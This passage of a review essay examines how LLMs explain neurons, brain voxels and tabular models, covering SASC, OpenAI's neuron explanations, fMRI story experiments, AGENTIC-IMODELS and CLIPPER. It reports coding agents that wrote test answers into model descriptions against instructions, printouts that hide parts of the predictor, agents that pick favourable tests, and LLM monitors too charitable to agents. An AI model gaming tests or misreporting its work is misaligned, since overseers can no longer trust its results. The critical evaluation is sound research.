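The score can also be high for an explanation that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all pets. Sentences about dogs will activate it about as much as sentences about pets in general, and unrelated sentences about tax law will barely activate it. "Dogs" and "pets" then get about the same score, although "dogs" is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, class SASC's score as a close variant of "mean activation difference", the average response when a concept is present minus the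 average when it is absent. They tested 18 ways of scoring explanations by making the concept much too narrow or much too broad, which should lower the score. Mean activation difference was among the 13 that failed at least one test, while correlation passed.

### Two language models and a neuron

In May 2023, the same month SASC appeared, OpenAI published a similar project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read texts alongside a neuron's response to each word or piece of a word, and wrote an explanation. Then, given the explanation but not the responses, GPT-4 had to predict the responses. The score, unlike SASC's, is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. This can catch an explanation that is too narrow. If the pets neuron is explained as "dogs", it will still respond to cats, where GPT-4 would predict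 no response. But the method relies on an LLM's predictions, whereas SASC measures the module's own response to new text.

The project covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an LLM from 2019. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text. An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found explanations that were far from faithful even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. When the auditors intervened on the neurons, the explanations had little or no power to predict the effect.

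Since then the work has become far cheaper, and most of it has moved from neurons to the features of SAEs. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The scoring has not improved as much. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules can score well without any explanation. OpenAI's test data list the texts that most excite a neuron first, followed by random ones. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity only in the first five texts had a correlation of 0.227 with the real responses, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using its explanations.

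A newer test shows an LLM a snippet with some words marked and asks whether the marked words fit the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, the word that most strongly activates a feature is usually exactly in the middle of the snippets that activate it. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle word is marked was right 97.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of snippet), compared with 83.8% for the LLM judges. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on the other snippets were placed at random, the rule would score 88.0% and would no longer clearly beat the judges.

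Chen did not find that the LLM judges were using the shortcut. The explanations also contain information. On snippets cut at random points, one model's predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.331 when it read the right explanations and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. But a published score is hard to interpret without the score that a rule ignoring the explanation would get. SASC is less exposed to this problem because its test sentences are generated from the explanation and the module itself supplies the response.

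Researchers in 2026 have tried several ways to get better explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several LLM agents to split a neuron with many meanings into separate explanations, which addresses SASC's assumption that one short description is enough. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an agent repeatedly propose, test and revise a hypothesis. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write explanations and scores them on both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effects on the LLM's output. An LLM usually still makes the final judgment, however. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to having LLMs both write and grade explanations with no correct answer to compare against. A low score may also mean that the feature itself has no coherent meaning, which better wording can't fix. Their system compares three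 explanations of each feature using three metrics, and asks a person to judge the cases most worth checking.

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked explanations differently in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one LLM to describe a whole list of a model's internal numbers in words, and a second to rebuild the list from the description. The rebuilt lists captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions usually get the theme right but still contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. A test like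 this is more convincing than a grade from an LLM because it uses the explanation to predict the effect of a change, then checks the prediction.

### Back to the scanner

Brain regions need a test of this kind even more, because SASC explains a fitted model of a voxel, and the explanation can match the model perfectly while the model is wrong about the brain. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations on the people whose brains the models described, in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, which *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted.

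The researchers used LLM embeddings to fit models to brain recordings of three people listening to podcast stories, then ran SASC on 500 voxels per person that the models predicted well. They narrowed these to the voxels with the highest "stability", meaning that models built on two different LLMs gave similar predictions about which phrases excite the voxel, and picked 17 per person with varied explanations. GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph had a theme, such as food preparation, laughter or measurements, meant to excite one voxel.

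The three people returned to the scanner and read the stories, which appeared on a screen at about the speed of conversation. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes them as hearing the stories in some places and reading them in another, but the paper is clear that the main experiments used reading. One person also heard five of the stories in synthetic speech, and the effect was slightly weaker but still statistically significant.

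Of the 51 voxels, 41 were more active during their own paragraphs than during the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations and was significant in each person. This increase is small, but fMRI is noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect explanation could have raised activity in most voxels by only about 0.4 to 0.7, though this estimate depends on a cutoff they had to choose. In the person who read the most stories, activity rose by 0.79 for "measurements" and 0.60 for "food preparation", but fell slightly for "surprise", "emotion" and "hair & clothing".

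Antonello and colleagues looked into why some voxels failed. The paragraphs matched their explanations, and the fitted models predicted strong responses to them as intended, so the most likely cause is that the fitted models were wrong about those voxels. More stable voxels responded more strongly. Computing stability takes little processing and no new scan, so it could help researchers decide which explanations to trust.

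### Places, foods and clock times

The same method works on whole brain regions, including three that neuroscientists associate with places: RSC (short for retrosplenial cortex), PPA (parahippocampal place area) and OPA (occipital place area). Stories written for any one of these regions excited all three. The researchers then looked for explanations that could be used to excite one region but not the other two, and had GPT-4 write new stories based on them.

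In one person, this worked for RSC, with "location names", and for PPA, with "unappetizing foods". It failed for OPA because stories about spatial positions and directions still excited all three regions. In a second person, it worked for all three. Microsoft Research's statement that the method "teased the three apart" is true for only one of the two people.

The ordinary explanation for PPA, a place area, was "scenes and settings", which fits what neuroscientists already believed. The stranger label, "unappetizing foods", comes from a search for whatever separates PPA from its neighbours, and a feature that separates two regions may have little to do with the main function of either.

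The team also searched the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, for small specialised areas that nobody had mapped. They divided it into more than 500 candidate areas in each of two people and kept those with stable explanations. New stories significantly excited 47 of 73 areas in one person, but only 21 of 128 in the other. Some areas in similar places in both people responded to the same themes: dialogue ("said", "told"), clock times, measurements, and one person noticing another ("the guard spotted us"). This agreement makes the findings more believable, but the low success rate in the second person shows that an explanation can be stable and still fail when tested with new stories.

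### Cause and correlation

In ordinary podcasts, food tends to come up together with kitchens and families. If a voxel's activity rises whenever someone talks about cooking, the recordings alone can't show which of these it responds to. In the new experiment, the researchers chose the topic of each paragraph. When the response rose, as the explanation had predicted, something in the paragraph had caused it. The researchers could also separate themes that usually occur together. For example, the stories for RSC included place names but avoided directions.

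As with stories about journeys, a voxel may still be responding to something broader than the explanation, or to something that appeared alongside it. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", and its activity did rise during paragraphs about birthdays. Antonello and colleagues doubt that anybody has a brain area for birthdays, and think the voxel more likely responds to social gatherings. Scanning the brain does not remove this problem, which also arose with dogs and pets, but testing the voxel with stories about weddings and funerals might distinguish the two explanations.

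The prompts for the stories also included some of the phrases that had strongly activated the fitted model, so the experiment tested a little more than the explanation. As a check, the researchers looked at other voxels with the same explanation. Their responses also rose, by about 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.19 for the target voxels, so most of the effect seems to come from the theme.

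Many voxels probably respond to several things. Using the questions from Singh's 35-question study, the researchers found that a model with only the best question for each voxel predicted activity about half as well as a full model. When they wrote stories for two explanations of the same voxel, usually only one worked.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The researchers tried and failed to find stories that would separate five regions of the "language network" that some neuroscientists believe all do the same job. This gives that belief some support, but not the strong support the researchers claim. The method also failed to isolate OPA in one person and succeeded in another, so a failure can be due to the method as well as the brain.

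Each person's data serve as a separate experiment, so three people are enough to show that the method can work, but not how common any of these areas is among people in general. The success rate of 41 in 51 is weak evidence about the rest of the brain, because the researchers chose those 51 voxels for being well predicted and stable.

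## Should models be readable by AI agents as well as by people?

Singh's earlier readable models were meant for people, but *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) seeks models that AI agents can read. It responds to the growth of agentic data science, in which an agent (an LLM that can run programs and act on the results) takes a dataset and a question, chooses a model, fits it, reads the output and writes up a conclusion. The agent's tools, including Singh's own imodels package, produce output for people, often as charts or long tables that an agent may misread. The researchers want models that agents can read because they expect agents to do most data analysis eventually. The 2019 definition of interpretability tied relevance to a human audience, whereas these models are meant for an LLM audience.

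### How the method works

A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, gets one Python file to edit. The file defines a type of model that can be fitted to data, make predictions and print a description of itself. In each round, the agent changes the code, runs two evaluations, and records the idea and its scores. There are usually 50 to 200 rounds. The agent's instructions are to create new kinds of model rather than change the settings of known ones.

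One evaluation measures how well the models predict on 65 datasets. The researchers rank all the models on each dataset by the size of their errors, average each model's ranks and divide by the number of models. The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

The other measures simulatability, which is how well a reader can work out a model's predictions from its written description alone. In one test, the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, and a third feature, x₂, has no effect. Ridge regression, a standard linear method, fits these data and prints

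y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

An LLM (GPT-4o in the main runs) then receives this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0, but not the data or the code. The right answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and the LLM passes if it comes close enough. In the paper's example, it passed three of four questions. It failed to find the x₀ that would produce a target prediction, although the equation was enough to work it out.

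In some of these 200 tests, the LLM has to identify which feature matters most. Others involve curves, thresholds or 20 features. The coding agent works with 43 development tests, and the researchers held out the other 157 to see whether the models stayed readable when the questions changed. A model's readability score is the share of tests that the LLM passes.

Nine runs produced 467 working models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones. The existing models showed the usual trade-off between predicting well and being readable. TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables, had a rank of 0.16, but the LLM passed only 17% of the held-out tests when working from TabPFN's description. Linear regression scored 69% on those tests but predicted far less well. An evolved model called HingeEBM had a rank of 0.19 and a score of 71%, so it predicted almost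 as well as TabPFN and seemed as readable as linear regression.

### The printed equation and the predictor underneath

HingeEBM gets much of this result by leaving parts of the model out of its printout. It first fits each feature with an effect that can bend at two points. If the errors still contain enough of a pattern, it fits them with an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per feature. Its predictions use both stages, but the printout omits the EBM and reduces each bent effect to a single slope. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

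In one of the paper's examples, the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

If x₂ is −2 and the other features are 0, this equation gives about −3.2. The true value is −0.6, and the actual prediction should be close to that because the hidden EBM captures the bend. A person or agent who relies on the equation is off by about 2.6 and gets no warning. Singh and colleagues describe 1.54 as approximating the average effect of x₂, but it is the slope for positive values.

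The equation is therefore not faithful to the model, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to it. HingeEBM is typical, since eight of the ten evolved models that the paper highlights have a display designed separately from the predictor. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | Prediction rank | Readability score | What the printout leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | Bends in the effects, and an EBM |
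| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | A random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Gradient-boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | Apparently little |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | Apparently nothing (a tree with four leaves) |

The models that predict best are the hardest to read. SparseSignedBasisPursuit beats linear regression on both prediction and readability, but it predicts much less accurately than TabPFN.

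The readability tests detect only some of this. Many of them use data from straight-line formulas, where there is no bend to hide and the EBM is probably never used. The readability score also doesn't use the 65 datasets on which HingeEBM was ranked. The rank of 0.19 and the readability score of 0.71 may therefore describe the model under different conditions.

Singh and colleagues present the separate display as a useful design that the coding agents found. This view has some merit, since an agent that only needs the direction and rough size of an effect may do better with a simple equation than with an exact description it can't follow. But HingeEBM's printout leaves out the typical gap between the equation and the predictions, which it could include.

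### Can the readability score be trusted?

Some evolved models printed the answers to the development tests in their own descriptions, although the prompt forbade it. This was most common with Codex at its highest effort setting. The held-out tests revealed the problem, and Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions from the coding agent in future. They say most models did generalise, with a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores. But that figure excludes the models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores. Excluding them raises the correlation whatever caused the gap, so 0.65 overstates how well the models generalised.

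The researchers also argue that the score is useful because it correlates strongly with performance on real analyses. The paper gives no figure for that correlation.

The scores also depend on which LLM reads the model. GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly when the description didn't contain the answer, while GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM scored only 50%. The two LLMs still mostly agreed on which models were more readable (a correlation of 0.83). When the researchers reran the full search with GPT-5.4, the best models scored 71% to 73%, slightly above the 69% for linear regression.

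Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more general problem with using LLMs as readers. They asked LLMs to predict the output of text classifiers, and explanations of the classifiers helped only a little, probably because the LLMs could classify the texts themselves. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation just revealed the original names and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Singh's tests largely avoid the first problem, because an LLM has no prior knowledge of invented data with features called x₀ and x₁, but printing the test answers is much like the second problem of revealing the class names.

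No people took the tests. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the score reflects readability for humans.

### Do agents analyse data better with these models?

To find out, the researchers used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets that each come with a research question and an expert analysis. One question is whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Four agents analysed each dataset with standard tools, then again with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and rated the agents' work from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

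| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

A prompt that recommends a package might help whatever the package contains. To test this, the researchers used the same wording with the name of an older package, either imodels or interpretML. This changed the Copilot scores by at most 3.4% in either direction and raised Codex's by less than 3%. These controls rule out the recommendation alone as the cause of the improvement with the evolved models, but they may not rule out the effect of better instructions. The evolved models came with a guide for agents, and the paper doesn't mention one for the other packages.

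Stronger agents gained less. Agents have improved since these tests, so the result for Codex is probably the best guide to how much a current agent would gain.

Another weakness is the judge, GPT-4o, which also scored readability while the models evolved. Singh and colleagues reply that judging is easier because experts wrote the reference analyses. GPT-4o also wasn't grading its own work. But it rated how close each analysis came to the reference, and nobody reports checking its ratings against a person's.

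### Whether the agent's conclusion is sound

An agent can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the data. Singh had co-authored a paper on this problem a month earlier, with his former supervisor Bin Yu as last author. In that paper, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 BLADE datasets and asked it to answer each question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also gave it versions with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

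For both versions, they made five kinds of change that shouldn't affect a good analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or stating in the question that the answer is surely yes. They ran each change 20 times, which gave 100 answers for the real data and 100 for the shuffled data. A "yes" then has to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data must be reliably above 50, and the two sets of answers must overlap by less than 0.2, where

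overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

and each f is the distribution of the agent's answers. An overlap of 1 means that the agent responds to real data exactly as it does to noise.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about Californian schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent leaned towards yes without clearly distinguishing the data from noise. A single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11. An agent also reviewed the analyses and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the real frequency at only 0.34, and at 0.18 on shuffled data. The agent sometimes found a strong relationship in shuffled data because it misunderstood statistical significance or relied on whichever test gave the most favourable result.

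At least one of the changes is less harmless than the researchers say. It swaps the column names, which could mislead a careful person too. Human analysts also disagree. In an earlier project, 29 teams studied the red-card question, and 76% of their reports supported a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs.

The two papers are in some tension over Crofoot, a dataset about contests between groups of capuchin monkeys. The dataset failed both checks, so a "yes" answer from it has little support. But Singh and colleagues count it as a success for the evolved models, because these models let agents report the direction of particular effects, which raised completeness by 2.7 points for both Codex and Claude Code. The experts' analysis may well include those directions. Still, HingeEBM prints its coefficients without any measure of uncertainty, so an agent can easily report a weak effect too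 confidently. Repeated runs and a comparison with noise are necessary even when a model's output is readable.

### The case for human readers

People need to be able to read a model to check what an agent has done. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) mentions METR, an independent evaluator that recently investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text-matching rules for sorting the messages from OpenAI's agents. LLMs could have sorted the messages directly, but METR had found that LLMs tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably.

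Kumar and colleagues built a system called CLIPPER, in which an LLM writes such rules from data. Like an Aug-imodel, it needs an LLM only while learning. In each round, the LLM sees up to 100 examples and writes one short rule in Python. The rule gets the weight

α = ½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where p and q are the total weights of the positive and negative examples that it matches, and ε is a small constant. CLIPPER then gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, and asks for another rule. In a run on census data, one rule predicted an income above $50,000 for people who were married, at least 30, had a bachelor's degree or more and worked at least 40 hours a week. It had p = 0.141, q = 0.016 and ε = 0.002, so its weight was about 1.04. To make a prediction, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the matching rules and a default value, and nothing else is hidden underneath.

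On tables, CLIPPER was about as accurate as SLIPPER, the older rule learner it is based on. On short texts, its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER, when both used the same lists of words. The median model had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings, though one model had 74. The researchers cite another study to say people can inspect models of typical size, but they didn't test this with people either.

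Some of what AI systems have learned may not fit into a dozen rules. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, worry that humans will fall behind in understanding AI, so they want LLMs to teach people. They use "agentic" in almost the opposite sense to Singh, to mean that an agent explains things to a person. Over a long conversation, the LLM would track what the person knows and adapt its explanations. A chess system, for example, could set puzzles to teach a player a concept that no human had thought of. This goes further than the interactive explanation in Singh's position paper, where the user mostly asks the questions.

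The proposal, from Google DeepMind, includes no experiment. Kim and colleagues admit that conversation may give an incomplete picture and is a poor choice for a model that might be deceptive. They would use LLMs as stand-ins for people during development, but the goal is still for real people to learn. They would measure this by asking the player to recognise the new concept in unfamiliar positions, which is a simulatability test with a human reader. Singh's 200 tests could also use human readers, since each consists of a printed model and a question that a person could answer.

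It makes sense to design the output of routine analysis steps for the agent that will read it. When a person is responsible for the result, as in a court or hospital, that person also needs a model they can check. A tree with four leaves or a short list of rules can serve both readers. HingeEBM's printout is easy for both to read, but neither can use it to check the model's predictions.
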